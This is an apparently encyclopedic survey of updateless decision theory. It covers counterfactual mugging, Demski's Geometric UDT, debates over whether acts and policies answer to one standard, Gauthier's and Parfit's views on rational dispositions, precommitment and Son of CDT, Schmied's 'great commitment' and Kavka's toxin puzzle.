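Open-mindedness also exposes an agent to exploitation. A normal driver who expects Alice to revise her prior can drive on just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. A critic in the comments fears that agents would race to behave strangely to shape each other's priors. One reply was that if Alice had thought of crazy drivers from the start, she would have wanted to swerve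 anyway.

None of this helps the woman who pays Omega every week, since she had thought of both heads and tails from the beginning. Demski's wiki entry, also called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, uses the term more broadly, for theories that allow some changes in probability without fully updating. Demski has considered requiring an agent to update on every fact after a delay. She would then pay for a while and stop. But if she stops after 100 weeks, she gives up $4,950 in advance value for every week after that. She could have foreseen this loss, so the requirement brings back the dynamic inconsistency that UDT was meant to remove.

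Demski doesn't insist on this requirement. He argues for some change of this kind because we are unsure which prior is the right one. If a capable AI could find out which of two priors was really ours, we would want it to do so and use that one, rather than keep compromising between them.

### Choosing how much to forget

We can also think of an updateless agent as following the advice of someone who knows less than she does. In the original theory, this adviser knows nothing that the agent has observed. Such an adviser may be unable to work out a policy, or even to say what the agent wants. The agent could therefore choose a better-informed adviser, who has forgotten only some of what the agent knows.

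This makes the theory more practical, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of adviser. Someone who has just seen tails will pay if she follows an adviser who has forgotten the toss, and refuse if she follows one who remembers it. If she chooses between them by what she now knows, she will pick the one who saves her $100. If she chooses by what she used to believe, she already needs the prior that the choice of adviser was supposed to provide.

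### Bargaining between hypothetical selves

The weights could instead come from a bargain over the policy between the version of the agent who sees heads and the version who sees tails. In the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the policy that maximizes the product of their gains, with each gain measured from what that version would get if the talks failed. Demski gives a toy example in which Omega comes five times, the agent starts with $500, and each version would have nothing if the talks failed.

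| Times she would pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops, while a follower of UDT who values every dollar equally pays all five times. But this result depends on assuming that both versions get nothing if their talks fail. If they refused to pay Omega, both would keep their $500. Compared with that outcome, the version who sees tails loses money with every payment, so she would never agree to one. Demski accepts that she gains nothing from this bargain, and supposes that it might be part of a larger one.

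Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal whose parties are hypotheses about what one values. In his example, the designers of a superintelligent AI know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. The AI will find out which within seconds. Puppies are worth 90 if people value puppies, and rainbows are worth 100 if people value rainbows. The results depend on whether these values concern only the actual world or also other possible worlds.

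| Policy | Actual world only | Other worlds as well |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the left-hand column, an AI following UDT learns what people value and makes it. In the right-hand column, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT prevents this by starting from the policy an updateful agent would choose, which is to make what people value. It allows departures from that policy only if they don't reduce the value of the outcome under any hypothesis. Among those, it picks the one with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. Always making rainbows would reduce the value of the outcome from 90 to 0 if people value puppies, so the AI keeps making what people value.

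The designers accept an expected value of 95 instead of 100 under their own probabilities, which Demski calls the honest prior. The policy is still optimal under a different, "fair" prior, which here gives rainbows a probability of about 47% and puppies about 53%. All four policies are equally good under that prior.

A reader objected that if the designers' values extend to every world, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be right if people valued both things a little, but that they value only one of them and don't know which. He claims that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. It is never worse than the updateful policy, but it isn't always better than making rainbows. If people value rainbows, always making them is worth 200 and Geometric UDT yields 100, so the designers give up 100 in that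 case in exchange for protection against the worst case.

The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product is never above zero, and a real improvement scores no higher than the starting policy. Demski suggests that a policy might need the support of only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but he hasn't worked this out.

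Its verdict on counterfactual mugging depends on what the agent thinks she is unsure about. If she cares equally about her winnings on heads and on tails, there is only one hypothesis, and she pays. If she cares only about the actual world, whichever that is, heads and tails become separate parties. The tails party vetoes the payment, so she refuses to pay, as an updateful agent would.

### When the choice of prior matters

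For many decisions, the exact prior hardly matters. With the payoffs given earlier, Parfit's hitchhiker should have a policy of paying if he thinks the driver predicts correctly more than about 53% of the time. Alice, who threatened to beat up Bob if he stole from her, should retaliate if the threat makes theft less than one sixth as likely as it would otherwise be. People who disagree about these probabilities can use ordinary evidence about drivers and thieves to settle the disagreement.

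That evidence has to come from observation. Alice learned how thieves behave by watching them, and she also observed that Bob has stolen. She should use what she learned about thieves to judge her policies, but she shouldn't let Bob's theft change how she weighs them. With a prior that covered everything, she would do this automatically, because her response to Bob affects how likely he was to steal but not how thieves behave in general. Nobody has such a prior, but in a case like this we can tell what someone with one would do, unless it included bizarre hypotheses that changed the answer.

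In counterfactual mugging, the agent should pay if her prior gives heads more than about a 1% chance, so it hardly matters whether the coin was exactly fair. Her decision depends on whether the prior already includes the result. For a coin, it is natural to use a prior that leaves the result out, since she could have thought about the offer before the toss. If the offer depends on a digit of pi instead, there was no time before the digit was settled, and whether the prior includes it depends on how much arithmetic we build in. Two agents can therefore both apply UDT correctly, and agree about the digit and everything Omega will do, yet differ on whether to pay because they use different priors.

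## Whether acts and policies answer to one standard

A critic and a defender of UDT can agree on the prior and on every calculation in the transparent-box problem, yet disagree about whether an agent who sees the million should leave the $1,000. Perhaps the critic is asking which act is best for someone who can see the million, while the defender is asking which policy is best when a predictor responds to policies. On this view, which we can call compatibilism, the questions are separate and both answers can be correct.

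In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, the LessWrong contributor Cole Wyeth distinguishes action theory, policy theory and agent theory. Action theory is about choosing the best action. Policy theory is about the best policy to have when the environment may read that policy directly. Agent theory is about how best to build an agent physically, so it has to allow for limited computing power. Demski attributes a similar view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. On this view, UDT applies to policies the test that EDT applies to actions, so it is unsurprising that their advice differs.

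### Acts, dispositions and rules

MacAskill develops a compatibilist view in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. We can evaluate many things besides acts, including characters, motives, sets of rules, decision procedures and dispositions (settled tendencies to act in certain ways). A theory is direct about the things it judges by their own consequences and indirect about the things it judges by their relation to something else.

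| Theory | What it judges directly | What makes an act right |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Its own expected effects |
| Rule consequentialism | Sets of rules | The best rules allow it |
| UDT | Policies | The best policy prescribes it |
| Global CDT | Acts, dispositions, rules and everything else | Its own expected effects |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly by asking which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would adopt the correct theory and do worse. MacAskill replies that his hopes for her would depend on the facts. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, but if he knew she didn't have it, he would hope she followed CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

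The gene example shows only that her following EDT would be good news, since it wouldn't protect her from the gene. MacAskill's own proposal, Global CDT, holds that the right choice among things of any kind we can evaluate is the one with the best expected effects. He illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

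According to Global CDT, defecting is the right act, but being a cooperative person may still be right, for example if other people can tell what a person is like and treat her accordingly. MacAskill thinks something similar is true of Parfit's hitchhiker. The hitchhiker is right to be disposed to pay, because otherwise the driver would leave him in the desert, but wrong to pay once he is in town. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling the disposition rational and the act irrational.

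In *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory*, Elias Schmied objects that Global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, a disposition to pay can only cost the agent money. If she never considered such offers beforehand, refusing is now both the right act and the right disposition under Global CDT, whereas under UDT she should pay. The two theories therefore differ over more than whether to call an act rational.

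A compatibilist could avoid this result by judging dispositions from an earlier moment. One of Schmied's readers describes such a theory, by the philosopher Justin Fisher. On this theory, the right disposition is the one an ideally rational agent would have adopted at some "critical point", given the information available then. If the critical point comes just before the toss, she should be disposed to pay, even if the question never occurred to her. If it comes at the beginning of time, the theory looks much like UDT. But someone has to choose the critical point, which is the same problem as choosing a prior.

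### The parallel with consequentialism

In the same discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran compares CDT and FDT to act and rule utilitarianism. He thinks both are right. CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision algorithm, and Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act.

Act consequentialists judge an act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialists judge it by a set of rules, which they judge by the consequences of people accepting them. In Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would do the most good if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it.

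Critics have long argued that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism, because the best rule would be to perform the best act every time. The same collapse happens to UDT in ordinary problems, where the best policy prescribes the best act after each observation. Rule consequentialists answer that accepting a rule has effects apart from the acts that follow from it. A predictor's response to a policy is an effect of this kind.

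Critics also ask why someone whose ultimate aim is to do the most good would follow a rule when she knows that breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that his ultimate aim is to systematize our moral convictions and find rules that we can defend impartially. A defender of UDT can't give this answer, because her aim is utility and most people's convictions about Bomb count against her. She has to say that pursuing utility means maximizing its expected value under the prior, which her critics deny.

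Preston Greene and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, question whether we needed to move from acts to rules. They describe a voter, Molly, who wants Stephen to become president but finds it inconvenient to vote. Suppose voting would reduce her welfare by 1 unit, Stephen's victory would be worth 10,000 units, and her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is only 0.1 units, so act consequentialism seems to imply that she should stay at home.

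Many people would ask her what would happen if everyone did that. Hooker's theory is instead about which rules to instil in the "overwhelming majority" of each new generation. He sets that majority at 90% rather than 100% because at 100% there would be no offenders to deter, so rules about punishing them would have drawbacks and no benefits. Greene and Levinstein find the figure arbitrary.

Their alternative, generalized act consequentialism, still evaluates Molly's act but uses a different decision theory. It takes into account "algorithmic dependencies", roughly, dependencies between the outputs of different people's decision procedures. Suppose 2,000 of Stephen's supporters will decide as Molly does, and their votes would raise his chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The expected benefit of their votes is 3,000 and the total burden of voting is 2,000, so she should vote.

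Greene and Levinstein think CDT counts too few dependencies and EDT too many. Their example against EDT is a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a follower of EDT buys useless vitamins because taking them is evidence of having a gene that prevents kidney disease.

If Greene and Levinstein are right, a theory can take account of what others would do without judging rules instead of acts. This weakens the compatibilist's diagnosis of the dispute over UDT. UDT 1.0 evaluates only the agent's response to her actual observation, and it still has her pay Omega. Greene and Levinstein's change alone would not make an updateful agent pay, because once she has seen tails, heads has a probability of 0 and no kind of dependency can give it any weight. UDT differs from its rivals mainly in that it doesn't conditionalise, and a theory can avoid conditionalising whether it ranks single responses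 or whole policies.

### From rational dispositions to rational acts

Long before anyone proposed UDT, philosophers were arguing about whether a rational disposition makes the resulting act rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compares straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for them at the time, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against the rest.

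Suppose that each player gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing. An agent's partner will cooperate only if she believes the agent is a constrained maximizer, and she judges correctly with probability t. An agent who is disposed to cooperate with her can expect 5t dollars, and one who is disposed to defect can expect t + 10(1 − t) = 10 − 9t dollars. The cooperative disposition is better if t is above about 71%. Gauthier argues that such a disposition is rational and that acting on it is therefore rational too, even when defecting would pay more.

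Edward McClennen defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated chooser who expects to abandon a good plan may have to pay for a way to bind herself to it. Parfit's hitchhiker gets a utility of 9 if he pays the driver, but only 7 if he must first spend 2 on a device that forces him to pay. A resolute hitchhiker would keep to the plan without the device.

Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, formalize a related idea, which they call resolute conditioning. Their example is an investor who will build either a wind farm or a nuclear reactor after an election. Beforehand, she ranks her four plans like this:

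| Rank | If the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind farm | Wind farm |
| 2 | Reactor | Wind farm |
| 3 | Reactor | Reactor |
| 4 | Wind farm | Reactor |

Suppose the Republican wins. If she had planned to build a wind farm if the Democrat won, she now prefers a wind farm, because the first plan beats the second. If she had planned to build a reactor if the Democrat won, she now prefers a reactor, because the third plan beats the fourth. Her present preference depends on what she would have done if the Democrat had won. By construction, she always wants to carry out the plan that looked best in advance.

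Yet resolute conditioning wouldn't make an expected utility maximizer pay Omega. It holds fixed what she gets on heads while she compares her options on tails. If her plan was to pay, she gets $10,000 on heads either way, so refusing looks $100 better. The framework that Grant and colleagues use assumes that what an agent chooses after one event can't affect what she receives after another, and Omega's offer violates this assumption.

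In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality".

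Gauthier could reply that the drug suspends the man's reasoning, whereas a constrained maximizer reasons throughout. Another of Parfit's cases avoids this reply. A man is at the mercy of someone who threatens to blow them both up unless he obeys. He makes himself visibly disposed to ignore all threats, so the other person has no reason to threaten him. If a threat comes anyway, ignoring it will kill them both. Parfit thinks the man was right to acquire this disposition but would be irrational to act on it once he is threatened.

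Gauthier later gave some ground. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent can still expect to do better by continuing than she would have done without the plan. We can apply this test to some of the earlier cases:

| Situation | Result of following the policy now | What she could expect without it | Gauthier's later test | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
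| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | 9 | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| Alice, after Bob's theft | −60 | −9 | Let it go | Retaliate |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse | Pay |
| Bomb | She burns to death | She loses just under $100 | Take Right | Take Left |

His later test matches UDT only in the hitchhiker case, where the agent's policy has helped him in the actual world. So someone can hold that a good plan makes it rational to act against one's present interests and still reject UDT.

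Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses arguments that have two steps. The first step is to evaluate deliberative procedures separately from actions. The second is to claim that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure even against one's preferences. Parfit can accept the first step, so the second needs an independent reason.

### Conflict within one agent

Demski offers such a reason. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes and don't fight each other. Demski thinks of an agent's decisions in the same way:

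1. An agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose.
2. Good advice serves the purposes of the agent who receives it.
3. Advice that considers each decision separately can make an agent's decisions work against each other.
4. So a theory that considers each decision separately can give an agent bad advice.

Much depends on what counts as conflict between decision-points. Someone who expected to prefer avocado but orders hummus after tasting both is not in conflict with her earlier self, who would have wanted her to do this. Demski suggests a more precise test, though he thinks others are possible. It treats each decision-point as a party with its own preferences, and finds conflict if another procedure would be a Pareto improvement, meaning better for at least one party and worse for none.

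Suppose that each party judges procedures by what she knows at the time.

| What the agent does | Alternative | Who would lose by the change? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $10 on heads and on tails in the coin problem | Take $20 both times | Nobody | Yes |
| Accepts every piece of Satan's apple | Stop after ten pieces | Nobody | Yes |
| Refuses Omega after tails | Pay | The agent who sees tails | No |
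| Takes both boxes when the million is visible | Leave the $1,000 | The agent who sees the million | No |

The test counts against CDT and EDT in Satan's Apple. Eve's beliefs about her situation don't improve as Satan offers her more pieces, and at every stage she would rather have stopped after ten pieces than take them all. A compatibilist who says each acceptance was the right act still has to give her better advice.

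But an agent who refuses Omega doesn't fail the test, because by then she knows that the coin landed tails and that paying would cost her $100. Adding a party who decides before the toss makes no difference, because although that party would prefer a policy of paying, switching to it would still be worse for the agent who sees tails.

Demski could get a stronger result by requiring every party to rank procedures by the prior. The agent who sees tails would then agree that paying is best. But an updateful agent can say that she always wanted to end up with as much money as possible in the actual world. She gave heads a probability of ½ because she didn't know how the coin would land, and now she does. Insisting that she keep using the prior would beg the question against her. Demski himself allows for such agents, since Geometric UDT lets someone who cares only about the actual world refuse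 to pay.

Her opponents can say that she is begging the question too. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene objects that standard decision theory gives a special status to the time of decision, and argues that this tends to make agents less successful. But the agent who sees tails favours her present view because she knows something she didn't know before, not merely because it is present.

Each side can appeal to what the agent wanted before the toss. She foresaw that the coin might land tails and wanted to be someone who would pay if it did. But if someone had told her that it *would* land tails, she would have wanted to refuse. The idea of a shared purpose doesn't settle which of these preferences she should now respect.

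### What compatibilism leaves open

Many defenders of UDT and FDT don't accept the compatibilist account of their view. Yudkowsky, replying to Easwaran in the discussion with Schmied, says that FDT evaluates the possible outputs of one fixed algorithm, which is deciding what its output will be. He denies that FDT compares different algorithms an agent might have. On this account, an agent who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 is choosing correctly at that moment, not just displaying a useful character trait.

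Schmied's essay offers critics a compromise in which decision theory covers which choices are rational and "commitment theory" covers how to make our future selves act irrationally. Dai thinks it is too early to give up the word "rational". He hopes for an account on which we should always do what is rational, and thinks we should rule this out before settling for less. Schmied answers that rationality might have two sides. Another reader doubts that anything philosophically interesting remains if FDT is no longer a theory of which acts are rational.

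The compromise also favours one side more than it appears to. An agent who can see the million has to decide whether to take the $1,000, and saying that each theory correctly answers its own question doesn't tell her which answer to act on. If the standard for acts should guide her, she should take the $1,000 and UDT is wrong about what she should do, whereas CDT is wrong if the standard for policies should guide her.

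Even if we accept MacAskill's answer, that the right act is the one with the best expected effects, we still have to decide how to compare policies. As *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* explains, comparing either acts or policies requires a rule about what to suppose different, what to hold fixed and what to let vary. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, her policy is evidence of the forecast but can't have caused it. CDT and EDT therefore disagree about which policy is best, just as they disagree about acts.

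Whether to adopt an updateless procedure is then a practical question, which a follower of CDT can answer by her own standard. Suppose that before the forecast she could become someone who would leave the $1,000. With the earlier figures, this change is worth $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010 if she meets the predictor. If she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting him, its expected value is about $9.79, so she should make the change only if it will cost her less than that in the rest of her life.

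## Following updateless policies by committing in advance

Someone who rejects UDT as the standard of rational choice may still have reason to act as it says. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could move someone who wasn't born an updateless agent to adopt policies like UDT's, when following them means doing things that look bad by her present beliefs. It separates four reasons:

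- She can commit in advance to policies that her own theory now recommends.
- She may care about what happens in possible worlds other than the one she observes.
- She may be unsure where she is, because Omega might be simulating her to make his prediction.
- She may reject every updateful theory and adopt UDT because nothing else is left.

Someone who adopts UDT because she rejects the alternatives gives up her old theory, whereas someone who adopts it for the other reasons can keep hers. She might reject CDT because it requires her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and EDT because it requires her to pay the predictor who writes to her about termites. The post expresses doubt that she should reject updateful theories merely because their followers refuse to pay Omega when they know the relevant digit of pi. They know that the world in which he rewards them is impossible, so they can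 reasonably think that they win by refusing.

The post gives more weight to a different objection, that updateful theories depend on self-locating beliefs (beliefs about which person, copy or moment one is). Some ways of forming these beliefs lead agents to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But an agent who adopts UDT for this reason still has to find a prior.

### What a commitment is worth

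The case for committing is clearest in Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver asks the man whether he will pay her $1,000 when they reach the city, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If we count being left there as 0, his prospects are:

Someone who would pay: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010

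Someone who wouldn't pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

A follower of CDT or EDT wouldn't pay once he was in the city, so the driver will probably leave him behind. But before he answers her, under both theories he should bind himself to pay if he can. CDT recommends this because it would cause her to believe him, and EDT because it would be excellent evidence that she will believe him. The commitment is worth $979,010, so he should accept any way of making it that costs less.

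Becoming someone who leaves the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent, was worth the same amount. Each policy pays $1,000 more there because the $1,000 starts out in a box rather than in his bank account, but the difference between the two policies is the same.

A follower of EDT can sometimes get this benefit without binding herself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold before she met the transparent boxes. If she can't see the million, she faces the original Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box. The blindfold doesn't help a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them.

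Defenders of the Binding Principle excuse CDT and EDT in some cases because the agent has no way to bind herself. An agent who can bind herself ought to do so, according to her own theory.

### Why the time of the commitment matters

CDT and EDT don't always recommend the same commitments. Suppose an agent hears about counterfactual mugging before it happens. On Monday, Omega will scan her brain and predict whether she would pay. On Tuesday, he will toss the coin, and on Wednesday, he will tell her how it landed. His predictions are always right. The table gives the expected gain from committing to pay at three times, compared with remaining someone who would refuse.

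| When she can commit | Gain according to CDT | Gain according to EDT | Theories that recommend committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the scan | $4,950 | $4,950 | Both |
| Tuesday night, before she hears the result | −$50 | $4,950 | EDT only |
| Wednesday, after she hears that it landed tails | −$100 | −$100 | Neither |

On Sunday, her commitment will cause Omega to predict that she would pay, so it gives her an even chance of winning $10,000 in exchange for an even chance of losing $100. By Tuesday night, Omega has made his prediction. A follower of CDT reasons that she can no longer influence it, so committing would give her an even chance of losing $100 without any benefit. A follower of EDT reasons that if she commits, Omega has almost certainly foreseen it, so committing is still good news.

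The coin has already landed by Tuesday night, but this makes no difference to either of them as long as they don't know the result. By Wednesday, both know that it landed tails and that committing would cost them $100 and gain them nothing. A follower of UDT pays on Wednesday without having committed to anything.

EDT's figure for Tuesday night depends on her commitment being evidence of what Omega found on Monday. As in the earlier tickle defence, if she already knew exactly what her brain was like on Monday, committing might tell her nothing new about his prediction, and EDT would agree with CDT.

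No agent can foresee every problem she will meet, so she can't make a separate commitment for each one. She can instead commit once to acting in every future problem as she would now want to commit to acting if she knew about it. A follower of theory X who does this becomes *Son of X*. The Arbital wiki entry *Son of CDT* describes the same step for a program. A CDT agent that can write the code for a new agent, and expects the new agent to face Newcomb's problem, will write Son of CDT.

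The table shows where Son of CDT, Son of EDT and UDT disagree. The agent pays under all three if she committed before the scan. If she committed after the scan but before hearing about the coin, she pays under Son of EDT but refuses under Son of CDT. If she already knew when she committed that the coin had landed tails, she was in effect "born into" the problem and had no reason to commit to paying, so she refuses under both and pays only under UDT.

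Son of CDT therefore treats similar predictors differently. Suppose two predictors each offer the agent Newcomb's problem. One scanned her the day before she made her commitment, and the other scanned her the day after. She takes both boxes from the earlier predictor and one box from the later. If each is right 99% of the time, she can expect $11,000 from the earlier one and $990,000 from the later one, though the two problems differ only in the date of the scan.

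Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that CDT is not the correct theory, since by its own standard its followers should abandon it for future problems but keep it for those already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Both sides agree that a follower of CDT should make the commitment, so the disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to know what to do next.

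Son of X also inherits X's standard for what counts as a reason. A follower of CDT would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast. Yudkowsky points out that she would refuse to commit to not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, even before the cancer spreads, because abstaining doesn't make her healthier. A follower of EDT who regards smoking as evidence of the lesion would make both commitments, and Son of EDT would still abstain from smoking.

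Becoming Son of X has one advantage over adopting UDT directly: the agent knows which prior to use, namely the beliefs she had when she made the commitment. Suppose Omega bases his offer on the 10,000th digit of pi. If she hadn't worked out that digit when she committed, and Omega makes his prediction later, she pays him. If she already knew the digit, she refuses, just as she refuses any offer based on whether 2 + 2 = 4. *Disentangling four motivations* treats this version of updatelessness as relatively unproblematic, but concludes that it can't justify ignoring anything the agent knew from the start.

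### One general commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes that people make this kind of commitment themselves. Elias Schmied begins with a blackmailer who can predict whether his victim will pay $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that the victim should commit in advance to not paying, if she can. Schmied then suggests that she commit to doing, in every case, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this "the great commitment" and invites his readers to make it on the spot.

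He claims that it gives the same practical advice as FDT, which he uses as an umbrella term that includes UDT. He also claims that nobody has to believe that burning to death in Bomb, or handing over money for nothing, is rational. An agent only has to accept that she should make the commitment as soon as possible, which seems to him true by definition.

Whether he is right depends on what "good to have committed to" means, and he leaves the details for later. If it means that committing looks good given what the agent knows and can still affect when she makes the general commitment, then it is nearly a tautology that she should make it. But in that case, making it only turns her into Son of X, and she won't pay Omega if she already knew when she committed that the coin had landed tails.

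Suppose instead that it means whatever would have looked good before she learned anything. Then she does pay, as she would under UDT, but the argument for making the commitment is no longer a tautology. If she first hears of the great commitment when Omega is already asking her for $100, making it in this broad form loses her $100 that she could have kept. By the standards of CDT and EDT, she would do better to make a narrower commitment that covers only future cases.

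Schmied is aware of the difference but thinks it matters almost not at all for people. It would matter only if someone had been predicting a person's earlier self accurately enough to tell whether she would make the great commitment or adopt FDT, and nobody has been doing that. This seems right, and it may be all that a reader looking for practical advice needs.

But it doesn't help with his main example. The predictor in his version of Bomb is long dead. If the agent made her commitment after the predictor's forecast, CDT gave her no reason to include taking the box with the bomb, so her commitment lets her save herself. If she follows EDT and committed before she saw the bomb, she did have a reason to include it, because the commitment was evidence that the box would be empty.

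The example is also evidence against the claim that the commitment requires no view of what is rational. The agent needs a theory to work out what she has committed to, and CDT and EDT give different answers. Schmied reasonably treats the choice between them as a separate question from whether to be updateless, but someone who commits on Tuesday night has to answer both.

She also has to decide what to do when the time comes. If the commitment has made it impossible for her to keep her money, she has no decision to make, and it doesn't matter what we call rational. If she can still keep it, she needs a reason not to, and on the view that paying is irrational, she has none. Schmied's second claim is therefore plausible only if the commitment binds her. This isn't his preferred way of presenting the theory, and he expects that anyone who tries to justify the choice in Bomb fully will run into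 metaphysical questions, such as whether unobserved alternatives are real.

### Whether a resolution can bind

A hitchhiker with a lawyer could sign a contract that would cost him more than $1,000 if he failed to pay. The great commitment is a resolution with no such contract to enforce it, and a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka suggests that an agent can't always make a resolution just because it would be useful.

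In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and she is free to change her mind after the money arrives.

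She would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But she foresees that by tomorrow afternoon she will already either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make her ill. So she expects not to drink it, and as long as she expects this, she doesn't intend to. Forming the intention now while planning to abandon it after midnight won't work either, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

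The billionaire has ruled out the usual ways round the problem. The agent may not sign an agreement to give all her money to her least favourite political party if she fails to drink, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't, or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He takes an intention to be a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act itself, such as its consequences. The prize gives the agent a reason to *intend* to drink but no reason to *drink*, so she can't form the intention, much as she couldn't make herself believe something for money. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, notes that most commentators have focused on when an intention is rational, and thinks the puzzle raises equally hard questions about what intending is.

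The intention is valuable even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers a version in which the agent states her intention to a lie detector, and cites estimates that current methods recognise both truth and lies 70% to 80% of the time. Suppose the detector is right 75% of the time and a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. If she sincerely says she will drink, and drinks whether or not she is paid, she can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $740,000. If she lies, she can expect 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $250,000. She would still be much better off with the intention, if she could form it.

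The hitchhiker is in the same position. If he follows CDT, he knows he will have no reason to pay once he reaches the city. On Kavka's account, he therefore can't intend to pay, however much he would gain from intending to, and the driver will catch him lying.

Gauthier would say that the agent has a reason to drink, because she is better off having formed the plan and carried it out than if she had never formed it, which is all his later test requires. Someone who agrees with him can intend to drink, and so can a follower of UDT, since both expect to have a reason to drink tomorrow. Neither needs to bind herself, because, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* observes, resolute choice doesn't require a separate stage of precommitment. People who reject the standard and only want the benefits of following it are the ones who have trouble forming the intention.

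As an exception, Kavka mentions in passing that an agent's promise to herself to drink could work if she were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. Schmied's great commitment seems to depend on making people somewhat like this. He describes it as a deep psychological change that produces a sense of loyalty to one's past self, and the agent in his version of Bomb takes the fatal box partly because she would hate herself if she didn't.

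If so, the commitment works by changing what the agent wants, as pride does for Schwarz's blackmail victim, and it binds her only as strongly as she dislikes breaking it. Suppose breaking a promise to herself would be as bad for her as losing $5,000. She will then pay Omega $100 and the driver $1,000, and both payments will be rational even by CDT's standard. But she won't drink a toxin that costs her $10,000, and since the scanner will detect this, she won't get the million either. She would take the box with the bomb only if she found breaking her word to herself worse than burning to death.

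Schmied accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake. He thinks such commitments are possible because people make smaller ones all the time. Someone may tell herself to get up early, and then get up even though she doesn't feel like it. The comparison is imperfect, because she usually still has some reason to get up in the morning, such as wanting to be fit. The hitchhiker who wants only money has no comparable reason to pay the driver.

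People can also commit themselves with outside help that the billionaire forbids, such as contracts and promises to others. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the agent has to foresee each problem and arrange something for it, which can be expensive. Committing would be easier for a program that can rewrite its own code, because it could remove its ability to change its decision.

### The cost of committing too early

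An agent who can commit to a policy has to decide when to do it. She has a reason to do it soon, since CDT won't recommend committing once a predictor has scanned her, and neither CDT nor EDT will once she knows how the coin landed. But the sooner she commits, the less she knows about which policy to choose.

Suppose a commitment is worth 10 to her if it suits the problem she will face and −10 if it doesn't. She is 70% confident that she has the right one, and a year's thought would make her 95% confident in the one she then chose. If she commits now, her expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If she waits a year, it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, if no predictor scans her before then. If one does, her commitment comes too late and she gets 0. If the probability of this is r, waiting is worth 9(1 − r), so she should wait if r is below about 56%.

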